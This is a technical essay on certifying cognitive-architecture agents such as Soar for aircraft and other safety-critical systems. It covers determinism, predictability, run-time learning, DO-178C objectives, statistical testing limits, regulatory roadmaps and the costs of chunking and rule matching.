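# Safety assurance for cognitive architectures in autonomous safety-critical systems: determinism, predictability and learning in service

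## Cognitive architectures and the meaning of determinism and predictability

A cognitive architecture is a fixed software framework of memories, a decision procedure and learning mechanisms, on which programmers build agents for different tasks. The two oldest and most widely used are Soar and ACT-R. Researchers have used them to control robots and simulated aircraft, and some would like to see them in vehicles that carry people. Such vehicles are safety-critical systems because a failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Before one enters service, an authority normally has to accept evidence that it is safe, and that evidence describes the system as it was when engineers tested and analysed it. If the agent goes on learning after approval, the evidence may no longer describe the system in use. Safety assurance for cognitive architectures is meant to address this mismatch.

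### The framework and what goes into it

In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), John Laird, one of Soar's creators, describes a cognitive architecture as task-independent infrastructure that learns, stores and applies an agent's knowledge, and stresses that it is not an algorithm for solving a particular problem. The official Soar manual uses "the Soar architecture" for the software common to all users and "a Soar program" for the knowledge somebody adds for a given task, without which the architecture cannot solve anything.

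An assessor therefore has two things to examine, the architecture and the program that runs on it. The architecture is C and C++ code that agent builders never touch, and learning cannot alter its modules or the connections between them, as Laird (2022) points out in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*. The program consists of rules and facts, which a learning agent adds to and adjusts. The word "fixed" in the definition applies only to the architecture, so the agent's behaviour can change a great deal while the architecture stays the same.

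### One pass through Soar's decision cycle

Soar keeps a description of the current situation in working memory and stores its skills as if-then rules in procedural memory. Its unit of action is the operator, which may be external (move forward, turn left) or internal (add two numbers, retrieve a fact). Laird explains Soar's decision cycle using the example of a mobile robot that has to pick up an object.

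At the start of each cycle, perception software writes new sensor data into working memory. All rules whose conditions match the new situation then fire in parallel. One rule might record that an object is close enough to pick up if it is within eight inches. Another might propose the operator "move forward" if the robot can see the object, has lined up with it, is not yet close enough and has nothing in its way. If somebody steps into the path, the conditions no longer match and Soar withdraws the proposal. Other rules compare the proposed operators by creating preferences, for example to mark one as better than another, as the best available or as rejected. Some preferences include a numerical estimate of future reward.

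When no more rules fire or retract, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select a single operator. Rules that test for the selected operator then fire and write a motor command into working memory. The output phase passes the command to the motors, and the cycle starts again. Laird says real-time behaviour needs a cycle time of around 50 milliseconds, and reports that Soar achieves this even with millions of items in long-term memory.

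If the preferences for selecting an operator are missing or in conflict, Soar reaches an impasse. It then opens a subordinate problem, in which it runs the same cycle to work out what to do, and it can store the answer as a new rule. If the preferences rate several operators as equally good, Soar picks one at random. In the Soar manual's example of three blocks on a table, six moves are possible at the start and the program may take any of them.

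Soar also has a semantic memory and an episodic memory. Semantic memory holds facts, such as a map of the building. A rule queries it with a partial description ("a room with a trash can"), and Soar returns the best match. Episodic memory stores a snapshot of the top level of working memory at the end of each decision, so the robot can look up where it last saw the object. According to Laird, some Soar agents have run for 30 days without interruption. An agent that records episodes for a month is no longer in its starting state, even if nobody has taught it anything, which matters for the definition of determinism below.

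ACT-R has the same general structure as Soar, but its designers built it mainly to model human thought, while Soar's designers aimed to build capable artificial agents. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of small buffers, whereas Soar's can grow without limit. ACT-R selects and fires one rule at a time, while Soar assembles each operator at run time from several rules that propose, evaluate and apply it. ACT-R also has a single store for long-term facts, where Soar has two. Laird considers the organisation of working memory perhaps the most fundamental of these differences.

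Developers now also use the term "cognitive architecture" for agents built around large language models, with stores of memory and a loop in which the model chooses the next action. Their structure is similar to Soar's, but the knowledge behind a choice in Soar consists of rules that a person can print out and read, while much of a language-model agent's knowledge is in the weights of a neural network. Some designs combine the two approaches. Members of the Soar group published work on prompting language models in 2022, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) used language models to write the rules that Soar runs.

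### Why engineers want such agents

Cognitive architectures are most attractive where a vehicle may meet situations its script does not cover. An underwater vehicle that has lost its communications link, for example, cannot ask an operator for instructions. *Autonomous Underwater Cognitive System for Adaptive Navigation* (Jayarathne, Rathnayaka and Peiris, 2025) proposes, for this setting, combining Soar with mapping software that works out the vehicle's position as it builds the map. The review *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) describes a drone system that Stenger, Fernando and Heni tested in simulation. A conventional planner drew up the mission assuming a well-known environment, and a Soar agent reacted to events the plan did not cover. Hanford and Long (2014) used Soar on a physical robot in *Development of a mobile robot system based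 on the soar cognitive architecture*. Their agent searched a building for an object, mapped the corridor intersections as it went, and used the map to find an efficient way back.

The example closest to certification is a co-pilot for an air taxi. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) present a Soar agent they wrote to assist a human pilot in a flight simulator. The pilot makes the final decision in both of the scenarios described. In the first, tall buildings degrade the satellite positioning (GPS). The agent detects that the GPS position disagrees with a laser scanner and an inertial unit and warns the pilot, who can accept or reject the warning. In the second, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot aborts the landing, and the agent suggests alternative sites and gives its reasons.

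They chose Soar for its several memories and its learning mechanisms, for rules in a logical form that verification tools can handle, and for models that run on embedded computers. Learning conflicts with verification, because a tool can only verify the rules that exist when somebody runs it, and learning can add rules later.

Soar has controlled more than 20 real robots, by Laird's count. The largest Soar system, TacAir-Soar, has more than 8,000 rules and flew simulated US military missions for training in the 1990s. This is decent evidence that such agents can do the work, but it is not a safety record, because a simulated crash harms no one and an indoor robot moves slowly.

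### What an authority asks for

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets the safety rules that apply to it. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner, 2022) quotes a more general definition from a committee of the US National Research Council, under which to certify is to assure that a product or process has certain stated properties and to record them in a certificate. Certification in this sense requires that someone can first state those properties.

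A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Assurance levels set how rigorous the developer must be. The worse the consequences of a failure, the higher the level and the more evidence the authority expects. Civil aviation, for example, grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

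Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) carried out their study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, half of it at NASA and half at the avionics maker Honeywell. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* describes safety requirements as resting on an assumption, which does not mention determinism, that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

### What counts as learning in service

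A system can change its behaviour without learning. A flight computer, for example, may look up its settings in a table by airspeed and air temperature. Its behaviour changes throughout the flight, but engineers worked out every entry beforehand and can check each one. Wilkinson and colleagues do not count this as adaptation, which they say requires active feedback, in which the system measures its performance against a goal, alters its own parameters, and measures again to see the effect. They divide this loop into four steps (collect, analyse, decide and act) and locate the difference in the decision step. With active feedback, that step can arrive at a setting nobody has examined, rather than only pick one prepared in advance.

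It also matters when a system learns. Engineers often use a learning algorithm to develop a system, then switch the learning off before the system enters service. Such a system is called frozen. Wilkinson and colleagues use "adaptive" broadly enough to include this kind of learning. The narrower term "run-time adaptation" covers only changes to a system's rules, parameters or structure that happen in service and are driven by feedback from the system's own operation. These changes may be continuous or occasional.

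A Soar agent can run with its learning mechanisms on or off. With them off, it still responds flexibly to new situations, but always from the same rules. Laird mentions an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Dice that improved its play by reinforcement learning, adjusting its preferences according to the rewards it received. The version that people could download to their phones for many years did not learn.

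In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) later added a limited form of run-time adaptation to the air-taxi co-pilot, so that it learns when the pilot wants to hear about a doubtful sensor. They divide the disagreement between sensors into four ranges. The agent never raises an alert in the normal range and always raises one in the most serious range. In the two ranges between, similar alerts become more likely in future if the pilot agrees with an alert, and less likely if the pilot disagrees.

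In some cases it is unclear whether storing new information should count as learning. Hanford and Long's robot stored a map and later acted on it, as much ordinary navigation software does, and few engineers would call that the kind of learning that raises safety concerns. But Soar's rules can use anything in its memories, including stored instructions for a task, so a new fact can change behaviour as much as a new rule can. Checking only for changes to the rules would miss this.

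Adaptation is desirable despite the trouble because designers who cannot know the exact conditions of use choose cautious settings that work tolerably across all of them without being ideal for any. A system that adjusts itself can, in principle, be both robust and well tuned to the conditions it meets. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, however, the adjustment may fail to settle on a good solution quickly enough, or may follow noise in the measurements instead of the real behaviour of the aircraft.

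### Determinism and predictability

A system is deterministic if it produces the same behaviour whenever the starting state and the sequence of inputs are the same. In their glossary, Wilkinson and colleagues define a deterministic system as one whose future states develop without randomness. A system is predictable if people can state and check its behaviour, within known limits, before they use it. The glossary does not define predictability, although Wilkinson and colleagues say it is what they care about. They observe that engineers often use "deterministic" for systems that do not adapt and "nondeterministic" for systems that do. They find that the words do not mark this distinction, so they avoid both in the rest of their study.

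Determinism depends only on the system, while predictability also depends on what the assessor knows, so a system can have either one without the other.

An altimeter with a filter that averages its last 100 readings can be highly predictable for most purposes without being strictly deterministic. If the errors in the readings are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one metre, two level flights at exactly the same height will give slightly different outputs. The filter software is deterministic, because it returns the same average whenever it is given the same 100 readings, but the altimeter and filter together are not. The average still has a standard deviation of only a tenth of a metre, so an engineer can say before take-off that it will be wrong by more than half a metre about six times in ten million.

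Software is also a source of noise. When several threads run at once, the order in which they access shared memory and the time at which a particular calculation is done can vary from run to run. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this need not matter if the design properly accounts for it and the whole computation finishes before its deadline. Soar's random choice between equally good operators can be treated similarly. An assessor who can list the candidates and show that each is safe does not need to know which one Soar will select.

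A system can also be deterministic but unpredictable, which is more troublesome. Even a frozen neural network, which is deterministic in the ordinary sense, may respond unsafely to inputs in a region that verification did not cover. Learning in service adds a further difficulty. Two identical air taxis might carry the learning co-pilot, with a learning rule that has no random element. If one pilot accepts every alert and the other dismisses them, then after some weeks the same moderate GPS error could trigger an alert in one cockpit but not in the other. An assessor could predict this difference only with a complete record of each pilot's responses. Wilkinson and colleagues make the same point when they write that one can predict an adaptive system's performance only by knowing its learning history.

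A little notation makes the difficulty plain. Let $x_t$ be the input at step $t$, $y_t$ the output, $w_t$ the short-lived contents of working memory and $\theta_t$ everything the agent has learned so far. Then

$$y_t = g(w_t, \theta_t, x_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = f(w_t, \theta_t, x_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = h(w_t, \theta_t, x_t).$$

If $f$, $g$ and $h$ contain no random term, the agent is deterministic. In a frozen system, $\theta_t$ stays at $\theta_0$, the value the assessor examined. In a learning system, $\theta_t$ depends on the starting state and on every input from $x_0$ to $x_{t-1}$. "The same starting state" must then include everything the agent has learned and remembered, and two aircraft with the same part numbers may never be in the same state again.

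Determinism is still useful because it lets engineers repeat a test and get the same result. It also lets investigators replay an accident if they have either a copy of the agent's memories from just before it or a log of everything since the last known state. But replay requires a recorded history, and at the time of approval there is no service history to replay. An assessor who wants to predict a learning agent's behaviour therefore has to account for every history it might plausibly have in service.

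## How certification evidence is built, and where run-time learning breaks it

An assessor cannot test every history that a learning agent might have in service, so it matters which parts of the usual evidence hold only if the system does not change. Civil aviation is a good example because its rules set out the evidence step by step.

Software in an airliner normally has to meet DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 to replace DO-178B of 1992. It consists of objectives, such as tracing source code to its requirements, and developers keep records showing that they have met each one. In principle, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts other means of compliance. But Jacklin (2008) points out in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that nobody has defined any, so developers generally treat the objectives as requirements.

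In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a survey for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) looked for the certification gaps that each kind of intelligent or adaptive algorithm leaves. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, they trace the difficulty to the assumption that verification can be complete before a system operates.

Wilkinson and colleagues give the most detailed account of where the difficulties arise. They worked through the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C in groups and asked why each might be harder to meet for an adaptive system. They found adaptive systems too diverse to assess in general, so they chose one example, a flight controller that estimates the aircraft's characteristics in flight and calculates new values for its own parameters. The new values take effect only when triggered, for example by a pilot's command or a detected failure. The study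 left out self-modifying code and genetic algorithms, which they expected to be extremely difficult to model.

A Soar agent that writes new rules is more like the systems they left out than like a controller that adjusts a few numbers, so their findings are more likely to understate than exaggerate the difficulty for cognitive architectures. There is less work on such agents, although Pyrgies has proposed a way to certify a learning drone agent in *Towards DO-178C certification of adaptive learning UAV agents*.

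### Hazards and assurance levels

The evidence starts with the aircraft, before anyone writes software. Engineers list the ways each function can fail and grade each failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or having no safety effect. The grade determines the software's assurance level. The standards body SAE covers this work in two guidelines, ARP4754 and ARP4761.

All of this assumes that the list of failures will still be right when the aircraft is in service. Run-time learning adds a kind of failure in which no part breaks and the code runs as written, but the system has learned the wrong thing. Nguyen (2018) warns in the slides *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* that incorrect learning is worse than none. Jacklin notes that a controller able to adapt quickly enough to save a damaged aircraft could also make a healthy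 one unflyable.

How much this matters depends on how the system uses the learned values. Wilkinson and colleagues compare several cases. If a system learns a parameter only to save fuel, engineers can confine the value to a safe range, and an error inside that range only wastes fuel. If a control law uses the same kind of estimate, an error inside the range makes the aircraft less tolerant of disturbances, and a sudden return to a default value could be dangerous. If the system sets its control gains directly, engineers may be unable to define either a safe range or a back-up. The case for approval may then rest entirely on analysis done before the aircraft flies.

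A developer can also reduce the certification burden by giving the system a smaller role. Jacklin's example is a Garmin autopilot in Cirrus aircraft with a wing-leveling button that can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. The authority certified it as part of the autopilot, a tool the pilot chooses to use, rather than as an automatic adaptive controller. The air-taxi co-pilot described earlier might claim a modest assurance level on similar grounds, because it only advises. The argument is weaker if pilots come to rely on its alerts, because an agent that learned to withhold them would then remove a safeguard.

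### From requirements to code

Developers next turn the aircraft's needs into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. At each stage, reviewers check that the lower level does everything the upper level calls for and nothing else. Some requirements, such as a limit imposed by the chosen processor, arise during development and don't come from a higher-level requirement. Developers have to send these "derived" requirements back to the safety team in case they introduce a hazard.

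Part of the air-taxi co-pilot fits this process well. An engineer can write down and test its fixed responses to the smallest and largest disagreements between sensors. In the two ranges between, the co-pilot learns from the pilot, so there is no fixed output to specify and the requirement has to be about the learning instead. One requirement might be that accepting an alert must never make a similar one less likely.

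Wilkinson and colleagues found this difficulty in nearly every objective on requirements. What the system has learned depends on its operating history, so it is hard to break a system requirement down into smaller ones that together describe everything the software may do. It is equally hard to show that a property established for the whole aircraft, such as stability, still holds after each stage of the breakdown. They also know of no reliable way to tell whether a set of requirements is complete.

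Traceability has the same problem. Under DO-178C, every piece of code should lead back to a requirement, and every requirement forward to code, so that reviewers can find functions nobody asked for. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that machine learning breaks this link even in a frozen system. A network's thousands of weights come from data, and engineers cannot derive them from the requirements or trace them back to specific ones.

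A frozen set of Soar rules is easier to trace, because a person can read each rule and match it to a requirement. Once the agent adds rules in service, some of its rules come from no requirement and have been seen by no reviewer. They may be sensible, but an auditor applying DO-178C would have to treat them as unintended functionality until someone showed otherwise.

The objectives for the code include checks on arithmetic overflow, memory use, conflicts between tasks and worst-case execution time, which is the longest the software can take to run on the aircraft's computer. Wilkinson and colleagues judged that limits on memory and time are harder to establish when what the system has learned can vary. The problem is worse for an agent whose memory grows, because a limit measured with 1,000 rules may not hold with 5,000.

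Run-time learning barely affects some certification objectives. Wilkinson and colleagues saw little or no extra difficulty in compiling the code and installing it on the target computer, conforming to coding standards, or keeping one program from interfering with another. In an earlier review of DO-178B, Jacklin similarly marked only six of the 25 listed kinds of document and activity as harder for adaptive systems: the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the life-cycle data and the overall plan for certification. The two reviews disagree about traceability, which Wilkinson and colleagues consider harder and Jacklin does not. For a cognitive architecture, Wilkinson and colleagues have the better case, because an auditor would need to trace learned rules too.

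### Showing that the learning settles

Jacklin sees the main task in certifying an adaptive controller as verifying that it learns the correct values, stays stable while learning, and learns quickly enough. Engineers can state these requirements, but testing them is hard because there may be no single correct answer to compare the results with.

The simplest case is one artificial neuron, which multiplies six inputs by six weights and adds the results. To solve for the six weights, the learner needs the correct outputs for at least six linearly independent sets of inputs. Real sensors often fail to supply such independent inputs. Two accelerometers on the same wing measure nearly the same motion, so the second adds little information. Many different sets of weights then fit the data equally well, and a tester cannot tell how far the learned weights are from the "true" ones.

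Learning can also go wrong when the controller is working well, because the error that drives it becomes very small and consists mostly of measurement noise. The learner may then start to fit the noise and drift away from a good solution. Engineers can keep disturbing the controls slightly to give the learner something to learn from, though this makes the controller perform worse in steady flight, or they can stop the learning when the error is low. Jacklin reports that both remedies are hard to verify on paper but fairly easy to try in simulation.

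The standard mathematical tool is Lyapunov's second method. Suppose the aircraft's deviation from its intended state is a vector $x$ that changes according to $\dot{x} = Ax$, where the matrix $A$ describes how the aircraft responds. The engineer looks for a function, usually

$$V(x) = x^{T}Px,$$

that is positive everywhere except at $x = 0$ and keeps falling as the system moves. $V$ behaves like stored energy, and if it always drains away then the deviation dies out.

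Jacklin has two technical objections to relying on this for certification. The proof depends on knowing $A$, but damage to the aircraft may change $A$, and the designers wanted adaptation for exactly that situation. The proof also guarantees that the system will eventually settle but sets no time limit, so the controller could recover too late to prevent a crash. A third objection is that few engineers can follow these proofs, and an official who cannot follow one may give it little credit.

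Wilkinson and colleagues are more hopeful, and point to newer designs such as L1 adaptive control, which separates the speed of adaptation from the guarantee of robustness. Neither argument applies easily to a cognitive architecture, because control theory deals with quantities that change smoothly, but an agent that gains one rule may switch abruptly from one course of action to another.

### Tests and structural coverage

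DO-178C testing starts from the requirements. For each one, the developer writes tests with normal and abnormal inputs and states the expected results in advance. In a learning system, both the inputs and what the system has learned can vary. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that even a single real-valued parameter has infinitely many possible values within a permitted range. They add that the tester often cannot say what output to expect, because the system reached its present state through learning that nobody observed.

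A common response is to run many simulations with different combinations of parameter values. The number of runs rises steeply with the number of parameters. Three parameters with five values each need $5^3 = 125$ runs (Jacklin gives 243, apparently having computed $3^5$), and ten need almost ten million. Sparse sampling keeps the number manageable but leaves large regions unexplored, which Jacklin considers unacceptable for certification. Tools that steer the search towards the conditions in which stability falls fastest can find failures in fewer runs, but they cannot show that none remain.

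Structural coverage is a check on how thorough the tests are. The developer records which parts of the code ran during testing, and any part that did not run is either untested or unnecessary. The weakest form requires every statement to run. A stronger form requires every decision to come out both true and false. The strictest, modified condition/decision coverage, also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. If the software raises an alert when two sensors disagree and the aircraft is low, three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true.

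These measures work because the behaviour of conventional software is in its code. In a neural network, most of the behaviour is in the weights, and the same few loops of arithmetic run whatever the weights are. A single test may therefore execute every statement but reveal almost nothing about how the network will respond to other inputs. Soar is similar because its C and C++ code matches and fires whatever rules it holds. Laboratory tests could cover all of that code, and the coverage figure would stay the same however many rules the agent learned afterwards. A developer could instead count the rules that fired during testing, but a rule learned in service starts out untested.

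Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that structural coverage cannot measure how much of the learned state the developer has verified. They identify two techniques that did not exist when they wrote in 2016. One would divide the possible learned states into a manageable number of classes whose members behave alike, so that testing one member would cover the rest. The other would measure how many of those classes the evidence covers. Dividing the states this way is particularly difficult for rules, where changing one condition can completely alter the agent's choice.

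### Configuration control

Every approved version of airborne software has an identifier, and the developer must be able to show that the copy in the aircraft is the verified version. Before changing the software, engineers analyse what the change could affect, including the original safety assessment. They then repeat any necessary verification and record the result.

An agent that learns in service changes itself without any of these steps. Yet Jacklin counts configuration management as no harder for adaptive systems, and Wilkinson and colleagues do not list it among the difficult objectives. They probably had controllers in mind, whose programs stay the same while only some numbers in memory change, as they do in any computer that stores data.

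This defence is weaker than it looks, because DO-178C also covers parameter data items, which are files such as databases that affect what the software does without being part of its code. Developers have to show that these files are correct and complete. A Soar agent's rules and stored facts do the same job, and a learning agent changes them during operation. To identify the rules, a part number has to cover them as well as the architecture, but it is then out of date as soon as the agent learns something.

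According to the FAA, the developer of a frozen system may record data in service, train a new version on it and install that version, provided that each new version goes through safety assurance first. An authority might also approve a defined set of changes in advance. In both cases, people decide when the system changes and can examine the new version before anyone depends on it.

### Whether the standards require determinism

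Under the relevant DO-178C objectives, the requirements, the architecture and the source code must be verifiable. Wilkinson and colleagues mention determinism when they explain what the objectives are for, giving an architecture that is "deterministic" and predictable as one of the aims. The objectives therefore support a narrower claim than the one engineers often make, that a learning system cannot pass DO-178C because it is not deterministic.

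Determinism alone would not meet the objective. Wilkinson and colleagues consider their example controller deterministic given its full starting state, but they still list the difficulty of verifying its behaviour in every configuration it might reach.

Nguyen says that designers could in theory make an adaptive controller deterministic, for instance by starting a network from fixed weights instead of random ones. In practice, turbulence and noise would still vary from flight to flight. Nguyen recommends removing sources of non-determinism where possible and keeping the number of adaptive parameters small. The second step helps verification more.

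The official vocabulary is not settled. The FAA describes a frozen machine-learning system as fixed and deterministic. WG-114, a working group at the European standards body EUROCAE that is writing a standard for such systems, describes AI systems in its terms of reference as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Both descriptions can apply to the same trained network. The disagreement matters a good deal only if an assessor relies on the label instead of asking what evidence there is about the network's behaviour.

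Some developers argue that adaptive software can meet every item in DO-178B with existing methods. Jacklin agrees that they could produce all the documents, but the standard has no measure of whether a plan for testing a learning system is good enough. The authority and its designated engineers must make that judgement, and they had no earlier approvals to compare with. Ten years later, Nguyen reported that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace, and repeated Jacklin's list of gaps. Military users have been less cautious. Wilkinson and colleagues mention adaptive control in a production guided bomb.

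Wilkinson and colleagues proposed using analysis to make up for the limits of testing. The developer would build a safety case for the whole system, derive from it the properties that must hold whatever the system learns, and then use mathematical proof and simulation to show that the software preserves them. They thought this would fit within existing regulations without major change, but admitted that some of the necessary tools did not exist. They recommended trying the method on a real adaptive system.

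### How much testing would be enough

If the learning cannot be analysed, a developer might hope to run the system for long enough to show that it is safe. The arithmetic is discouraging even for a system that never changes. Suppose it fails at random with a constant rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour. The probability of seeing no failures in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than $\lambda$, the developer needs a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

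$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

According to Jacklin, certifiers often want a failure rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour for a single critical system. Demonstrating this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. A large test programme could manage the 300,000 hours needed for a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour, but not the billions needed for $10^{-9}$, so evidence for the most critical software has to come mainly from how people designed, reviewed and analysed it.

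Learning removes the assumption that $\lambda$ is constant. If the failure rate depends on what the system has learned, $\theta_t$, the probability of no failures becomes

$$\exp\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(\theta_t)\,dt\right).$$

A failure-free run then supports a claim only about the average failure rate over the states the system passed through. For example, 300,000 failure-free hours support an average rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour. But if the agent learned an important new rule 1,000 hours ago, the hours since then support only a rate below $3 \times 10^{-3}$ per hour, a bound 300 times weaker. The earlier hours were run without that rule, so they count towards the present agent only if analysis shows that the rule does not affect safety.

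Run-time learning also makes it harder to pool evidence across a fleet. Running a thousand identical frozen systems for an hour yields a thousand hours of evidence that applies to all of them. If the systems keep learning, they become less alike, and the record of one becomes increasingly weak evidence about the others.

Their hours still provide some evidence. If a developer starts 1,000 copies from the same state and runs each for 300 hours without a failure, the total again supports an average failure rate below $10^{-5}$, but only for the first 300 hours of learning. The copies must also meet conditions like those in service. A developer could use this result by resetting every aircraft to the original state after 300 hours, but the aircraft would lose what they had learned.

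Testing by cases works no better than testing by hours. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues considered whether the US Department of Defense could license autonomous systems based on accumulated evidence. They call comprehensive testing impractical for adaptive systems, whose response to the same input can change over time.

### How rule-makers have responded

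The FAA's July 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is frozen before service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Developers can assure a learned system during design, although the FAA accepts that this needs new methods. The FAA's earlier *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* found that existing software practices do not cover learning from data. For a learning system, the FAA says developers cannot qualify each version, so assurance has to address the learning process or be part of it.

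The FAA gives this second problem a lower priority. It thought agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, but expected work on learning systems to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. It also says learning systems may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring of performance or repeated certification. Wilkinson and colleagues were more optimistic in 2016 and saw no need for major change.

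In its roadmap, the FAA tells developers to treat AI as a tool and holds the designer accountable for its behaviour, unless the law assigns that responsibility elsewhere. The designer of a learning agent would therefore have to answer for rules that nobody at the company had written or read, which is a strong commercial reason to leave the learning switched off.

The FAA also wants developers to gain experience on less critical functions first. It suggests that level D may be appropriate on small uncrewed aircraft, even for systems that could cause a loss of control. These aircraft are therefore a plausible place for early trials of learning agents, though a good record on them would not meet the standard for an airliner.

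SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, the first industry standard for machine learning in aircraft. Its first edition concentrates on offline supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples and freeze it before service. Publication has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE at one point aimed for the end of 2025, and released a draft for comment in August 2025 through its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

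Other industries often start from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems. Part 3 of the 2010 edition, which covers software, rates design techniques against four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. It marks both "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration" as not recommended for levels 2 to 4, though a developer may still use either technique after justifying it to the assessor. The first entry concerns AI that corrects faults, the second concerns moving software onto the remaining hardware after a failure, and neither was written for an agent that learns how to do its task.

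The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by their relationship to people. Level 1 systems assist a human, level 2 systems cooperate with one, and level 3 covers advanced automation, where a human may have little or no chance to intervene. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2. EASA did not present it as definitive guidance, but has since begun to apply its early concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

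Issue 02 did not cover symbolic AI, the family of logic-based and knowledge-based methods to which Soar's rules belong, but EASA noted there that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards such methods. EASA (2026) added symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and level 3 in its Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026. The proposed scope includes two of the techniques that Soar combines. Including them does not settle whether an agent may learn in flight, since a developer can use reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze the result before the aircraft enters service.

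## Where unpredictable behaviour arises inside the architecture

A cognitive architecture can change its own behaviour in several ways. Some make the agent's actions harder for an assessor to predict, some make its decision times harder to predict, and only a few make it non-deterministic. Timing matters as much as the choice of action, because a correct command to climb is useless if it comes too late for the aircraft to clear a hill.

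### New rules from solved problems

Soar creates new rules by chunking, which Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) presented as a general learning mechanism in *Chunking in Soar*. When an agent reaches an impasse, it works out an answer in a subproblem, and Soar keeps a trace of the rules that fired there. Soar then follows the trace back from the answer to facts that were present before the impasse. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, called a chunk, and the answer becomes its action.

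Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, give a schematic example. An agent knows facts A to F. In the subordinate problem, one rule derives G from A and B, two more derive H and I from C, D, E and F, and a last rule derives the answer J from H and I. Soar traces J back through H and I and writes the rule

$$C \wedge D \wedge E \wedge F \rightarrow J.$$

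The new rule omits A and B because J did not depend on them. Soar also replaces particular objects with variables, so a rule learned at one landing pad may apply at another. The next time its conditions hold, the rule supplies J at once and no impasse occurs.

Chunking has no random element, so it preserves determinism. Two copies of an agent with the same history will write the same rules. But chunking makes actions harder to predict, because a chunk can fire in situations that nobody tested. If the original reasoning left out the wind because the day was calm, the chunk will leave it out on a stormy day too.

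Even a valid chunk can make decisions worse. Tambe and Rosenbloom point out in *On the Masking Effect* that a learned rule may supply an answer so directly that the agent misses a better one its original reasoning could have found. Suppose the air-taxi co-pilot once compared all the landing sites within range and learned to suggest site B whenever its usual pad is blocked. If a closer site opens later, the chunk may still suggest B, and the agent will not repeat the comparison that would have revealed the closer site.

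A chunk is also available immediately, as *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) notes, which leaves no time for anyone to inspect it. By contrast, according to Laird, ACT-R combines pairs of rules that fire in succession and has to learn a new rule several times before using it. The Soar group has modified Soar to require similar repetition when modelling human learning, so a developer could probably add a delay for inspection.

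### Why one rule can be expensive to match

Each new rule also adds to Soar's work, because Soar must find which rules match whenever working memory changes. It uses an algorithm called Rete, which Doorenbos (1995) explains in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* using toy blocks. One rule matches when a block is on top of a second block, which is to the left of a third block that is red. Rete compiles such conditions into a network. One part of the network tests single facts, such as whether a block is red, and the other joins facts and checks that they refer to the same blocks.

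A token is a partly completed match. Rete stores its tokens, so when a fact changes, the algorithm repeats only the work that depends on that fact. Rules that begin with the same conditions can share part of the network. These savings make Rete much faster than checking every rule from scratch, but they do not limit the number of tokens a rule can generate.

Tambe and colleagues found that matching takes roughly the same time per token, so counting tokens is a good way to compare costs. They use the example of an agent that has to travel four steps across a grid on which every point has four neighbours. While the agent solves the problem one step at a time, the matcher generates four tokens per step. The chunk it learns has a condition for each step of the path: the starting point connects to some second point, which connects to some third point, and so on. Rete looks for every way to satisfy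 these conditions, so it has to follow every path of up to four steps from the start. This takes

$$4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340$$

tokens, all within a single step of the agent's reasoning. The 256 complete paths lead to only 25 different points, so most of the work is redundant.

More generally, if each of $D$ conditions can match $B$ facts, the number of tokens grows at least as fast as $B^D$. The agent cannot use its knowledge to shorten this search, because matching is a fixed process that its reasoning does not control. Tambe and colleagues also showed that the general matching problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

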